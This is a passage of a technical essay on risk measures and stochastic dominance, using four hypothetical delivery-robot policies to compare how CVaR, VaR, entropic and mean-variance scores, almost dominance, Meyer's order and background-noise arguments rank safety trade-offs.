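| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 9.48 | 9.68 | 9.5 | 9.29 |
| EVaR, 5% | 0 | 0.72 | 9.5 | −102 |

C ranks first in most rows, but the measures rank B and D differently. D ranks above B under CVaR at 5% but below it under EVaR at the same nominal level.

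Several of these formulas belong to one family. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, work with scores of the form

sup over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] }.

One can read t as an amount that the evaluator counts on in advance, and g as the value of ending up above or below it. If g subtracts 1/α for every point below t and adds nothing for points above it, the result is CVaR. A suitable exponential g gives the entropic measure, and g(u) = u − λu² gives mean-variance.

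### The axioms of coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that any sensible risk measure should satisfy, and called a measure *coherent* if it has all four. For a score ρ on returns, the properties are as follows.

- **Monotonicity:** if X is at least as high as Y whatever happens, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A policy that never does worse than another, under the same luck, cannot score lower.
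- **Translation invariance:** ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c. A guaranteed bonus of two points per episode raises a policy's score by two.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(kX) = k·ρ(X) for any k ≥ 0. Changing the units of reward does not change the ranking of policies, and doubling every stake doubles the score.
- **Superadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two robots together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores. (For losses the inequality points the other way, and the usual name is *subadditivity*.)

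| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR, spectral, EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus λ × variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Mean minus λ × standard deviation | no | yes | yes | yes |

VaR can miss the risk of running several robots together. Suppose two robots run independently under policy B. Each has a VaR of 10 at the 5% level, for a sum of 20. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, so the VaR of their combined return is only 10. An operator who checked each robot separately would miss this risk. Each robot has a CVaR of 4, and their combined CVaR is 9.8, which is at least the sum of 8 that superadditivity requires.

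Mean-variance scores have a more basic flaw, which is that they can rank a policy below one that never does better. Suppose one robot always returns 0 and another returns 10 in a tenth of its episodes and 0 in the rest. The second robot has mean 1 and variance 9, so with λ = 0.2 it scores 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8, below the first robot's score of 0. Replacing the variance with the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because the second robot then scores 1 − 3λ, which is negative for any λ above a third.

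A safety score should not penalize occasional good luck in this way, but the last two axioms are more open to dispute. Suppose two robots under D share a software fault, so that they always collide in the same episode. Their combined CVaR is exactly twice that of one robot. Under the entropic measure with β = 0.01, each robot scores 9.29 alone, but the pair scores only 13.6, well below double. This lower score seems more accurate if a double accident would overwhelm the nearest hospital or bankrupt the operator. Sadana and colleagues note that the entropic measure, unlike coherent ones, can let risk grow faster than the size of a position. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues against subadditivity on the ground that merging two banks can create extra risk. Coherence is therefore a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the entropic measure.

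### Choosing the risk level

CVaR is coherent at every level α, so coherence does not help in choosing α. Rockafellar and Uryasev give the worst 10%, 5% and 1% as commonly considered levels. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2021) lists levels that financial regulators have written into their rules. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, decided to move from VaR at the worst 1% to CVaR at the worst 2.5% for market risk. For insurers, the European Union's Solvency II rules use VaR at the worst 0.5%, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR at the worst 1%.

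These rules determine how much capital a firm must hold and were not designed to rank robots, but applying them to the four policies shows how much the ranking depends on which rule is used. Both VaR rules would put D first with a score of 10, ahead of C with 9.5, because collisions are rarer than one in 200. The Basel CVaR rule would put D second with 1.6, ahead of A and B with 0, while the Swiss rule would put D last.

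A designer has better ways to choose α than borrowing a level from finance. One is to start from how often the harm occurs. When α is much larger than the frequency of a catastrophe, ordinary episodes fill most of the tail and dilute the harm. D's collisions, for example, make up 2% of its worst 5% of episodes, 10% of its worst 1%, and all of its worst 0.1%. Another way is to use the dual form and ask by what factor the estimated probabilities could be too low. If engineers think a collision could be 50 times as likely as their tests suggest, α should be 2%. At that level, D scores −0.5 and falls just behind B.

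Making α as small as possible doesn't solve the problem either. At 0.1%, A and B both score 0, although B fails less often and dominates A at first order. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return, so a policy that causes a disaster once in a billion episodes scores the same as one that causes it often. CVaR is also hard to estimate at small levels, because 1,000 test episodes contain only one from the worst 0.1%.

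CVaR at least changes continuously with α, as Rockafellar and Uryasev prove for all distributions, so a slight error in α cannot make a score jump as it can with VaR. The score can still change a lot, as D's fall from 5.8 to −11 shows.

Even at a well-chosen level, distributions with different tails can have the same CVaR, because CVaR averages over the tail. Burzoni and colleagues illustrate this with two normally distributed losses. Expressed as returns, one has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.125, and the other has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a CVaR of about −1.33 at the worst 1%. At the worst 0.25%, the first has a CVaR of −1.39 and the second has a CVaR of −1.55.

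Their remedy is to set limits at several levels at once, which the optimization form of CVaR also allows. An operator might require a CVaR of at least 3 in the worst 5% of episodes and at least −10 in the worst 0.1%. B and C meet both requirements. A fails the first with a CVaR of 0, and D passes the first with 5.8 but fails the second with −200. The operator must then justify two levels and two limits instead of one α, and a policy could still do badly at a level between or beyond the two chosen.

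## How a dominance ranking differs from a risk measure

Burzoni and colleagues also consider setting a CVaR limit at every level, instead of at two, with the limits following a benchmark's CVaR curve. A policy that meets all of these limits has at least the benchmark's CVaR at every level, so it dominates the benchmark at second order. Many policies will meet some limits and miss others, and dominance then gives no ranking. A risk measure, however, ranks every pair of policies. We can reasonably ask that it at least not contradict dominance on the pairs that dominance ranks. A measure is *consistent* with FSD or SSD if it never gives a dominated policy the higher score.

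### Which measures agree with which order

VaR is consistent with FSD, because FSD requires at least as high a return at every quantile and VaR is one of those quantiles. It is not consistent with SSD. Robot C dominates robot A at second order, but VaR at the 10% level ranks A higher, at 10 against 9.5 for C. *Consistent Measures of Risk* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2008) shows that VaR is guaranteed to agree with SSD only at levels below the point where the two distribution functions first cross, which is 5% for A and C.

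Many practitioners replace CVaR with the average of all returns at or below the VaR, but this average can violate even FSD. For A at the 10% level, the VaR is 10 and the average is 9.5. Suppose an upgrade lets the robot earn 12 instead of 10 in half of all episodes and changes nothing else. The VaR is still 10, but the average now excludes the episodes that return 12, so failures make up a tenth of the remaining episodes and the average falls to 9. The CVaR at 10% is 5 both before and after the upgrade.

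Mean-variance scores also violate FSD, as in the earlier example where a robot that sometimes earns a bonus of 10 scores below one that never earns anything. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives another example, in which rewards are deterministic. The obviously optimal policy has a variance of 9T over T steps because the agent moves between states. Another policy has a variance of 4T, and a high enough penalty on variance makes the second policy score higher.

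One way to repair the mean-variance score is to cap the outcome before computing it, using whichever cap gives the highest score. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this *monotone* mean-variance score as the one an evaluator could get by disregarding part of the outcome. If a bonus of 10 arrives in a tenth of episodes and the penalty is 0.2 times the variance, the best cap is about 2.8, and the score rises from −0.8 to about 0.14. The repaired score never falls when outcomes improve, but *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out that it may not rise either. In this example, increasing the bonus from 10 to 1,000 would leave the score at about 0.14.

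Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, take a different route and penalize only deviations below the mean. Their *absolute semideviation* is E[max(μ − Z, 0)], where μ is the mean of Z. They prove that the mean minus k times this quantity is consistent with SSD if k is at most 1. The bonus example shows why k needs a limit. A robot that earns 10 with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 10p and a semideviation of 10p(1 − p), so its score is

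10p · [1 − k(1 − p)].

If k is at most 1, the score is positive for every p above zero. If k is greater than 1, the score is negative when p is small enough, and the robot ranks below one that never earns anything.

CVaR is consistent with SSD at every level, because one policy dominates another under SSD exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at all levels. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so it is consistent as well. The entropic measure ranks policies by the expected value of an exponential utility function, which is increasing and concave, so it is also consistent. EVaR subtracts a fixed penalty from the entropic score at each β and takes the maximum, so a policy whose entropic score is at least as high for every β also has at least as high an EVaR.

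| Risk measure | Consistent with FSD | Consistent with SSD |
|---|---|---|
| VaR | yes | no |
| Average of returns at or below the VaR | no | no |
| Mean minus λ × variance | no | no |
| Mean minus k × semideviation, k ≤ 1 | yes | yes |
| CVaR, spectral | yes | yes |
| Entropic, EVaR | yes | yes |

### Law-invariance

All the measures in the table are *law-invariant*, meaning that they depend only on the return distribution. Two policies with the same distribution therefore get the same score, even if they do badly in different episodes. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues, 2021) calls law-invariance the key property for statistical work because it lets a tester turn information about a distribution directly into a risk score.

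*Monetary Risk Measures* (2020) notes that a measure satisfying monotonicity and translation invariance is law-invariant exactly when it is consistent with FSD. If X dominates Y at first order, taking both returns at the same random quantile level produces copies with the same distributions as X and Y, and X's copy is never lower than Y's. X's copy then scores at least as high as Y's by monotonicity, and since law-invariance gives each copy the same score as its original, X scores at least as high as Y. Conversely, two policies with the same return distribution dominate each other, so a consistent measure must score them equally.

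SSD asks for more than law-invariance. Laeven, Rosazza Gianin and Zullino (2023), in *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures*, observe that consistency implies law-invariance but not the reverse, and VaR is the standard counterexample. What VaR lacks is *convexity*, a property that takes its name from measures of loss. For a score ρ on returns, it means

ρ(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≥ w·ρ(X) + (1 − w)·ρ(Y)

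for any weight w between 0 and 1. Blending two returns never scores less than the average of their scores. Coherent measures all have this property, and so does the entropic measure, although it is not coherent.

Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, show that every law-invariant convex measure is consistent with SSD. To see why, suppose one policy returns 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and a second returns the reverse. Both get the same score by law-invariance. An equal blend of the two returns 5 on every toss, and by convexity the blend scores at least as well as either policy, so a sure 5 never ranks below an even gamble between 0 and 10. The argument is similar with more outcomes, because if two equally long lists of returns have the same mean and one dominates the other at second order, the dominant list is a blend of rearrangements of the other.

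### What all consistent measures have in common

Mao and Wang also prove a converse, that every translation-invariant measure consistent with SSD is the minimum of a set of law-invariant convex measures. They write about losses, where lower is better, so for scores on returns the minimum becomes a maximum. In both cases, the result is the most favourable of a set of cautious assessments.

A policy is acceptable here if its score is at least zero. If Y is acceptable, so is every policy that dominates Y, because under a consistent score a dominating policy scores at least as high. Each acceptable policy therefore serves as a benchmark, and a new policy is acceptable exactly when its CVaR curve lies on or above the curve of at least one benchmark across all levels. This means every consistent measure can be built from CVaR at all levels, even if its formula does not mention CVaR.

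Taking the most favourable of several risk scores can destroy convexity. In one of Mao and Wang's examples, the score is the higher of CVaR at 50% and the midpoint between the mean and the worst return. Suppose one robot loses 2 points in half of all episodes, and another loses 2 points in a third of the episodes where the first one does. They score −1.5 and −0.67, which average −1.08. An equal blend of the two scores −1.33, so splitting a task equally between the robots scores worse than the average of their separate scores. Such measures arise naturally, for example when ten experts score a policy and a regulator discards the harshest score and uses the next harshest. The result is still consistent with SSD but may not be convex.

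Castagnoli and colleagues prove that, among SSD-consistent measures that are never more lenient than VaR at a given level, CVaR at that level is the closest to VaR. An operator who wants to stay as close to VaR as possible under these two conditions would therefore use CVaR.

### How little one score says about dominance

If X dominates Y at second order, X has at least as high a CVaR at every level, but a higher CVaR at one level does not imply a higher CVaR at any other. *When risk defies order* (Laudagé and Liebrich, 2025) compares a lottery that pays $1 million with probability 25% and otherwise nothing with a lottery that pays $400,000 with probability 75% and otherwise loses $100,000. In the worst 25% of cases, the first averages $0 and the second −$100,000. In the worst 50%, the first still averages $0, but the second averages $150,000. The CVaR curves cross at about the worst 31%,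 so the ranking depends on the level, and neither lottery dominates the other at second order.

If X scores strictly higher than Y under even one consistent score, then Y does not dominate X. A policy that alone has the highest score is therefore undominated, but a policy that ties for the highest score may be dominated. Under CVaR at 1%, for example, robots A and B both score 0, although B dominates A. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński find that, for their mean-semideviation scores with k below 1, only a policy with the same mean and semideviation can strictly dominate a top-scoring policy.

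Any attempt to enforce dominance with a score has the same asymmetry. Dai, Xue and colleagues note in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2023) that scores combining a mean with a risk measure give only a necessary condition for dominance. An algorithm that raises such a score may produce a policy that some risk-averse evaluators like less than the old one.

### The argument for dominance

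If a risk measure is easier to use and ranks every pair of policies, dominance needs some other advantage to justify using it. The argument for dominance has three premises.

1. The person whose values should decide is risk-averse, with a utility that is an increasing, concave function of return.
2. Nobody knows which function it is.
3. If every such function rates X at least as high as Y, that person does too, and nobody needs to know more in order to choose X.

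An operator may therefore replace Y with X whenever X dominates Y at second order, without choosing a risk level, a value of β or a weighting function. The reasoning is valid, so any weakness must be in the assumptions behind its premises.

They assume that the evaluator maximizes expected utility, which many theories of choice do not assume. In *rank-dependent* theories, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Mao and Wang point to a version by the economist Menahem Yaari (1987), in which cautious evaluators rank gambles by a spectral risk measure. These evaluators all respect SSD. More generally, consistency with SSD does not depend on the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. It is enough that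 the evaluator prefers more to less and never prefers a mean-preserving spread.

A regulator can also justify consistency with SSD without a theory of risk preferences. Suppose a firm's reserves cover its losses up to some amount and the public bears the rest. Mao and Wang show that consistency with SSD is equivalent to never giving one risk a better score than another if the first leaves the public with at least as large an expected loss at every level of reserves.

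Rank-dependent evaluators who overweight the best outcomes can disagree with second-order dominance. A policy that returns 9 in 99% of its episodes and 59 in the remaining 1% has a mean of 9.5, so robot C dominates it at second order. An evaluator who gives the best 1% of outcomes three times their proper weight values the policy at 0.97 × 9 + 0.03 × 59 = 10.5, and prefers it to C. This may be wishful thinking, but some evaluators have good reasons for utility functions that are not concave. If a parcel contains medicine that is useless when late, a customer wants the robot that is most likely to earn the full 10, and will choose A over C despite C's second-order dominance. Both evaluators still respect FSD, so it is the safer order to rely on when the evaluator's preferences are uncertain, though it ranks fewer pairs of policies.

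A dominance ranking can also assume less knowledge of the utility function than we have. Laudagé and Liebrich cite Leshno and Levy's (2002) comparison of a sure $1 with a 99% chance of $1 million. Nearly everyone would take the chance of a million, but SSD does not rank the two, because its class of utility functions includes that of a person who needs one dollar and has no use for more. Knowing even roughly how risk-averse the evaluator is would settle many such cases.

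### When the return leaves something out

Unanimity about return is of little use if the return measures the wrong thing, but some errors in the reward are harmless. If the true value of an episode is an increasing function of its recorded return, FSD in the recorded returns implies FSD in the true values. The same holds for SSD if the function is also concave, because composing two increasing concave functions gives another increasing concave function. If the function is not concave, SSD may not carry over to the true values. For example, suppose the true value of an on-time delivery is 12 instead of 10, while C's slow delivery is worth 9.5 as recorded. A's mean rises to 11.4, and C no longer dominates A.

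How the designer scores harm matters just as much. Robot D is undominated when a collision scores −200. If a collision scored −290 or lower, B would dominate D at second order. The class of evaluators stays the same, but every evaluator judges the scores the designer supplies. If the reward omits a harm altogether, no function of the return can account for it. A robot that saves time by cutting through a playground may then dominate, at first order, one that goes around.

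Another problem with law-invariance is that it makes the victims' identity irrelevant. Suppose two robots earn the same returns, except that the first collides in 10 episodes out of 10,000 and the second in 9. The second dominates at first order. If its collisions happen because its camera fails to detect wheelchairs, all nine victims will be wheelchair users, whereas the first robot's victims are a cross-section of the public. An evaluator who objects to concentrating harm on one group may well prefer the first robot because of who is harmed, a fact that the return distribution does not contain. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) studies measures that apply law-invariance only partially, so they can treat some equal distributions differently. A simpler remedy is to record a separate cost for each group.

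The timing of failures can also matter. Daníelsson and colleagues consider an investor who already holds other assets and cares about how a new one moves with them. Similarly, suppose a courier firm has people deliver whatever its robots fail to, except during storms, which affect 5% of deliveries. One robot fails at random in 5% of its deliveries. The other fails only in storms, in 4% of all deliveries. The second dominates the first at first order, but all its failures leave a customer without a parcel. With the first robot, that happens in only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of deliveries. To compare the policies properly, the firm should compute the return of the whole service under each robot.

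### Why dominance never trades average return for safety

Even with a perfect reward and a risk-averse evaluator, dominance on return never ranks a safer policy above one with a higher average return, however small the difference in averages and however large the difference in risk. Dominance of either order requires the dominant policy to have at least as high a mean, so it can favor a safer policy only when switching to it doesn't lower the average return, as when C replaces A.

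Second-order stochastic dominance (SSD) ranks one policy above another only if all risk-averse evaluators agree. Dai and colleagues observe that many decision-makers would give up some expected reward to avoid large losses. But evaluators differ in how much they would give up, and those who would give up almost nothing can prevent SSD from ranking the safer policy higher. This remains true even if exactly risk-neutral evaluators are excluded, because someone with exponential utility and β = 0.001 is strictly risk-averse and still ranks D above B.

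Choosing B for its safety, even though D's average return is 0.09 points higher, requires some further input, such as a separate cost for collisions. Suppose the reward counts only deliveries, so that a collision earns 0 like any other failed delivery. D's mean is then 9.99, and D dominates B at first order on return, but B has fewer collisions. A limit of one collision in 10,000 episodes excludes D and leaves B as the best of the remaining robots, with an average return 0.29 points per episode lower than D's.

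Another option is to compare policies with a reference. Dai and colleagues maximize an objective over the policies whose return dominates the reference, so that no risk-averse evaluator prefers the reference to the result. With A as the reference and the original scores, B and C qualify, but D does not because its worst outcome is lower than A's. B is chosen because it has a higher mean than C. With C as the reference, only C itself qualifies, and the operator gives up 0.29 points of average return instead of 0.09. The choice of reference therefore determines how much average return the operator gives up for the guarantee.

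The operator can also set a minimum degree of risk aversion. Laudagé and Liebrich study orders of this kind, which go back to Meyer (1977). These orders measure risk aversion by −u″/u′, the curvature of utility relative to its slope. For exponential utility, this equals β at every return. A minimum of 0.0034 at every return excludes enough nearly risk-neutral evaluators that all the rest prefer B to D. With a minimum of 0.003, at least one remaining evaluator still prefers D.

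## What to do when neither policy dominates

Setting a minimum degree of risk aversion is one of several ways to choose between two policies when neither dominates the other. Such pairs are common because both kinds of dominance are only *partial orders*. They are transitive (if X dominates Y and Y dominates W, then X dominates W), and two different distributions can't dominate each other, but many pairs remain unranked. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) points out that there may therefore be no best policy, meaning one that dominates all the others.

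Undominated policies usually exist. With a finite list, one can start at any policy and keep moving to one that strictly dominates the current one. Because dominance is transitive, the search never returns to an earlier policy, so it must end at an undominated one. An infinite list may have none. For example, if the policies return 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on with certainty, each policy is dominated by the next. Cen and colleagues prove that an undominated policy exists if the return distribution changes continuously with the policy's parameters and the set of allowed parameters is compact, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own limits.

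The undominated set can be large. Suppose the operator can run robot D on a randomly chosen fraction of deliveries and robot C on the rest. A larger share for D raises both the average return and the chance of a collision, so none of these mixtures dominates another. The set also depends on which policies are available. A new route that always earned 9.8 would dominate all four robots, because a sure return dominates every policy with a lower mean. An operator who can't decide between B, C and D may do better to look for a fifth policy than to keep comparing those three.

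### Ignoring extreme preferences

*Almost stochastic dominance*, which Leshno and Levy proposed in 2002, excludes evaluators with extreme preferences. The first-order test of whether D almost dominates A divides the area where F_D lies above F_A, which counts against D, by the total area between the two distribution functions. D almost dominates A if this *violation share* is no higher than a limit ε, which the operator sets below one half.

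Between −200 and 0, F_D is 0.001 and F_A is 0, so the area against D is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. Between 0 and 10, F_A is 0.05 and F_D is still 0.001, so the area in D's favour is 0.049 × 10 = 0.49. The violation share is 0.2/0.69, or about 29%.

The integral from the proof of first-order dominance shows whose objections this limit ignores:

E[u(D)] − E[u(A)] = ∫ u′(z) [F_A(z) − F_D(z)] dz.

If the slope u′ stays between m and M, D's expected utility minus A's is at least 0.49m − 0.2M, which is nonnegative when M is at most 2.45 times m. In general, a limit of ε includes every evaluator whose steepest slope is at most 1/ε − 1 times the flattest. The evaluator in the first section who multiplied every loss by k has a slope ratio of k and preferred A to D once k exceeded 2.45, so a limit of 29% excludes the people who mind a collision most.

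Leshno and Levy were considering a different kind of case, such as the choice between a sure $1 and a 99% chance of $1 million. There, the area against the gamble is 0.01 and the area in its favour is about 990,000, so the violation share is about one in 100 million. A limit that low excludes only people who value some dollars at least 99 million times as much as others, and few would object to excluding them. Someone who counts a collision at three times its score is not extreme in this way, especially since the score of −200 was itself a rough judgment.

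The rule also never favours a safer policy over one with a higher average return. The area in D's favour minus the area against it equals D's mean minus A's, so a policy's violation share is below one half only if it has the higher mean. A therefore cannot almost dominate D at any permitted limit. Making the collision a thousand times worse and a thousand times rarer would not change this, because the area against D would still be 0.2.

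### Ignoring mild risk aversion

Meyer's order instead excludes the least risk-averse people by requiring a minimum degree of risk aversion. *Meyer Risk Measures* (Laudagé and Liebrich, 2026) gives a convenient test for it. The test is to convert every return z into v(z), where v is a utility function with exactly the minimum risk aversion, and then check the converted distributions for second-order dominance. This works because the utility of anyone at least as risk-averse as v is an increasing concave function of v.

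For a minimum risk aversion of 0.01, v(z) = −e^(−0.01z), which converts a return of 10 into −0.905, 0 into −1 and −200 into −7.389. We only need to compare the policies' average shortfalls at these three converted values.

| Target | Average shortfall of A | Average shortfall of D |
|---|---|---|
| −7.389 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| −0.905 | 0.0048 | 0.0065 |

A never has a larger shortfall than D, so everyone whose risk aversion is at least 0.01 at every return prefers A to D. By the same test, they also prefer B and C to D. The lowest minimum risk aversion that guarantees a preference for A over D is about 0.0076.

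Anyone who meets the minimum of 0.01 gives a point at −200 at least e^2.1, or about eight, times as much weight as a point at 10. A violation limit of 29% admits only people for whom that ratio is 2.45 or less. No one belongs to both groups, and everyone in one group prefers A to D, while everyone in the other prefers D to A. A claim that "all reasonable evaluators" prefer a policy is therefore of little use without a definition of "reasonable".

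Settling a choice can require a high minimum risk aversion. Laudagé and Liebrich motivate the order with the two lotteries from the previous section, and find it reasonable to prefer the 25% chance of $1 million, which cannot lose money. Everyone whose risk aversion is at least about 0.000011 per dollar shares that preference. But at that level, a person with exponential utility would pay about $46,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100,000, and many people would pay much less. Among the robots, ranking C above B takes a minimum of about 0.1. A point at −200 then counts for at least a billion times as much as a point at 10, so a minimum high enough to decide between a slow robot and a slightly unreliable one also treats collisions as almost infinitely bad.

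Meyer's order also conflicts with CVaR. Everyone whose risk aversion is above the 0.01 minimum prefers A to D, but CVaR at 5% is 5.8 for D and only 0 for A. Laudagé and Liebrich show that the conflict is general. Apart from the worst possible return, scores that are consistent with such a minimum typically cannot be positively homogeneous, as CVaR is. Suppose a score is consistent with a minimum of 0.01. Multiplying all returns by 1,000 has the same effect as keeping the original returns and raising the minimum to 10. A positively homogeneous score ranks policies the same way on both scales, so it would also have to be consistent with a minimum of 10 and, by the same argument, with any higher minimum, until only the worst outcome mattered. The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous, and it is consistent with the minimum whenever β is at least that high.

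### Measuring the size of the violation

Instead of excluding evaluators, a designer can measure how strongly they object. Cen and colleagues define a measure of violation that, at second order, reads

Ω(X, Y) = max over t of [S_X(t) − S_Y(t)],

where S(t) is the average shortfall below a target t, and t runs over a range fixed in advance. If Ω(X, Y) is zero or less, X dominates Y on that range. If it is positive, it is the most that anyone with a fixed target would lose, in points, from a switch to X. The table gives Ω for choosing the policy in each row over the policy in each column, with targets from −200 to 10.

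| | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose B | – | 0.285 | 0.09 |
| Choose C | 0.2 | – | 0.29 |
| Choose D | 0.2 | 0.2095 | – |

Choosing the policy with the smaller violation in each pair leads to a cycle, with B chosen over D (0.09 against 0.2), D over C (0.2095 against 0.29) and C over B (0.2 against 0.285). Choosing the policy whose largest violation is smallest breaks the cycle, but it selects D, because a loss of 200 points in one episode out of a thousand adds only about 0.2 to a policy's average shortfall and so counts the same as a small, frequent loss.

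Cen and colleagues use Ω in a more limited way, in a training method that switches to a new policy only when Ω is negative by some margin. This method removes dominated policies but doesn't choose among undominated ones, and if it started at D it would stay there.

### Choosing within the undominated set

The simplest approach is to discard the dominated policies and choose among the rest by another method, such as a risk measure. If the risk measure is consistent with dominance, it ranks an undominated policy first except in ties, so discarding the dominated policies rarely changes the outcome. Discarding them helps more when the measure is not consistent with dominance. For example, VaR at 10% gives A, B and D the same score of 10, and removing A first at least prevents the operator from choosing a robot that is worse than B in every respect.

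Another option is to ask a person. In a thousand episodes, D delivers 999 parcels on time and hits one person, while B delivers 970 and hits nobody. A city council or an insurer doesn't need to know anything about utility functions to decide whether 29 more parcels delivered on time justify a collision, and their answer doesn't depend on the designer's guess of −200. However, asking people takes time, they may disagree, and it is impractical inside a training process that compares thousands of policies.

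A third option is to keep the reference policy unless a new policy dominates it. When neither dominates, the outcome then depends on which policy is the reference. An operator who already runs D has to keep it, even if D is unsafe.

Cen and colleagues find another weakness in the common version of this approach, which maximizes average return among the policies that dominate the reference. It ranks two such policies equally if their average returns are equal, even if one dominates the other. If B were unavailable and A were the reference, A and C would tie at 9.5, although every risk-averse evaluator rates C at least as high as A. Breaking ties by dominance would fix this.

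### Adding background uncertainty

All these approaches compare two policies in isolation, but an operator's total result may also depend on other things, such as fuel prices or the rest of the business. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that adding an independent risk can make one policy dominate even when neither does in isolation. For policies with returns X and Y, there is a random amount Z, independent of both, for which X + Z dominates Y + Z at first order if and only if X has the higher mean.

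For example, choosing robot D over robot A changes the chance of reaching any total s in two ways. D delivers more often, which raises the chance by 0.049 times the probability that Z lies in the 10 points just below s. D also has collisions, which lower it by 0.001 times the probability that Z lies in the 200 points just above s. If Z were spread evenly, the two effects would be proportional to 0.049 × 10 = 0.49 and 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, which are the two areas from almost dominance. D would come out ahead because it has the higher mean.

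No noise is spread evenly over all numbers, so the difficulty lies in the tails. When s is very low, the 200 points above it are closer to the centre of the noise and hold far more probability than the 10 points below it. With normally distributed noise, the ratio of these two probabilities grows without limit as s falls, so the collisions eventually outweigh the deliveries and D fails to dominate A, however large the standard deviation. In a *Laplace* distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its centre, the ratio is constant throughout the lower tail. If the scale is 140 points, so that the density halves every 97 points, the ratio is about 46. This is less than 49, the ratio of D's advantage in deliveries to its disadvantage in collisions, so D dominates A at first order.

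With the noise added, everyone who prefers more to less should choose D, including people who preferred A before. Independent noise multiplies E[e^(−βX)] by the same factor, E[e^(−βZ)], for every policy, so a finite factor cannot change the ranking of an evaluator with exponential utility. Pomatto and colleagues use this argument to show that the noise generally needs thick tails, with an infinite factor for some exponential. With the Laplace noise above, the factor is infinite for every β of at least 1/140, or about 0.0071. The evaluators who would object to D, including the one with β = 0.01, therefore get an expected utility of minus infinity from both robots. The dominance is real, but it depends on noise with tails so thick that these evaluators can no longer rank any policies.

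The theorem also requires unbounded noise in cases like this one. If Z had a lowest possible value, the worst total under D would be lower than the worst total under A, so D could not dominate A. The combined returns of other robots in the fleet therefore cannot serve as the background, because each robot's return has a lowest possible value.

Pomatto and colleagues prove a second-order version for policies with equal means, in which adding some independent noise to both returns makes the policy with the lower variance dominate. Policy G returns 0 in a tenth of its episodes and 10 in the rest, while the altered version of policy H returns 7.9 or 18.9. Both have a mean of 9, but G has the lower variance, so with suitable noise every risk-averse evaluator whose expected utility is finite rates G at least as high. Enough noise hides H's advantage, which is that it never fails badly.

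For small gambles, the amount of background noise needed can be plausible. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes taking the gamble dominate refusing it. They compare this noise with the risk of unemployment or of a change in house prices. Its distribution is a mixture that is 99% normal, and the remaining 1% supplies the thick tails.

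### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

The philosopher Christian Tarsney independently discovered the same effect and built a theory of rational choice on it. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available alternative dominates it at first order. Most decision theorists accept that nobody should choose a dominated option, but the claim that every other option is permissible is controversial.

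Without background uncertainty, this rule is extremely lax. It permits someone to save 10 lives with probability 0.51 instead of 1,000 lives with probability 0.5, because the first option has the better chance of saving anybody. Tarsney replies that people who care about the total amount of good in the world are never without background uncertainty, since they have little idea how much good the world already contains. For this uncertainty to create dominance, his argument needs four conditions:

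- The background is independent of the choice and of its direct results.
- The value of the background and the value of the option's own results add up.
- The tails of the background are at least as thick as those of a Laplace distribution.
- The background is widely spread compared with what is at stake.

He argues for thick tails on the grounds that thinner ones would require absurd confidence. A person would have to consider the world's total value vastly more likely to lie in one narrow interval than in the next, at magnitudes where no evidence could tell the two apart. Uncertainty between several distributions also supports thick tails, because a mixture inherits the thickest tails of its parts. He puts the spread between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the background at the value of at least a billion lives.

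Under these conditions, the rule comes close to maximizing expected value in ordinary cases. In one of Tarsney's examples, an action kills one person with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability p. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25. With a Laplace background that has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre, the action dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. If success would save 2,000 people, the action's expected value is positive when p is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only when p is above about 0.003, twelve times as high. For any background, there is a probability of success below which a gamble cannot dominate a sure benefit, however large its payoff. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it allows people to turn down tiny chances of enormous rewards.

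The same threshold applies to disasters, which is a drawback in safety work. With the Laplace noise of scale 140, A cannot dominate D however low the collision score. Avoiding collisions by switching from D to A raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most 0.001, the probability of a collision. But the switch also causes missed deliveries, which lower the chance of reaching some totals near the centre of the noise by almost 0.0017 before that gain is counted. If a collision scored −2 million, the rule would still permit D, although D's average return would be about −1,990.

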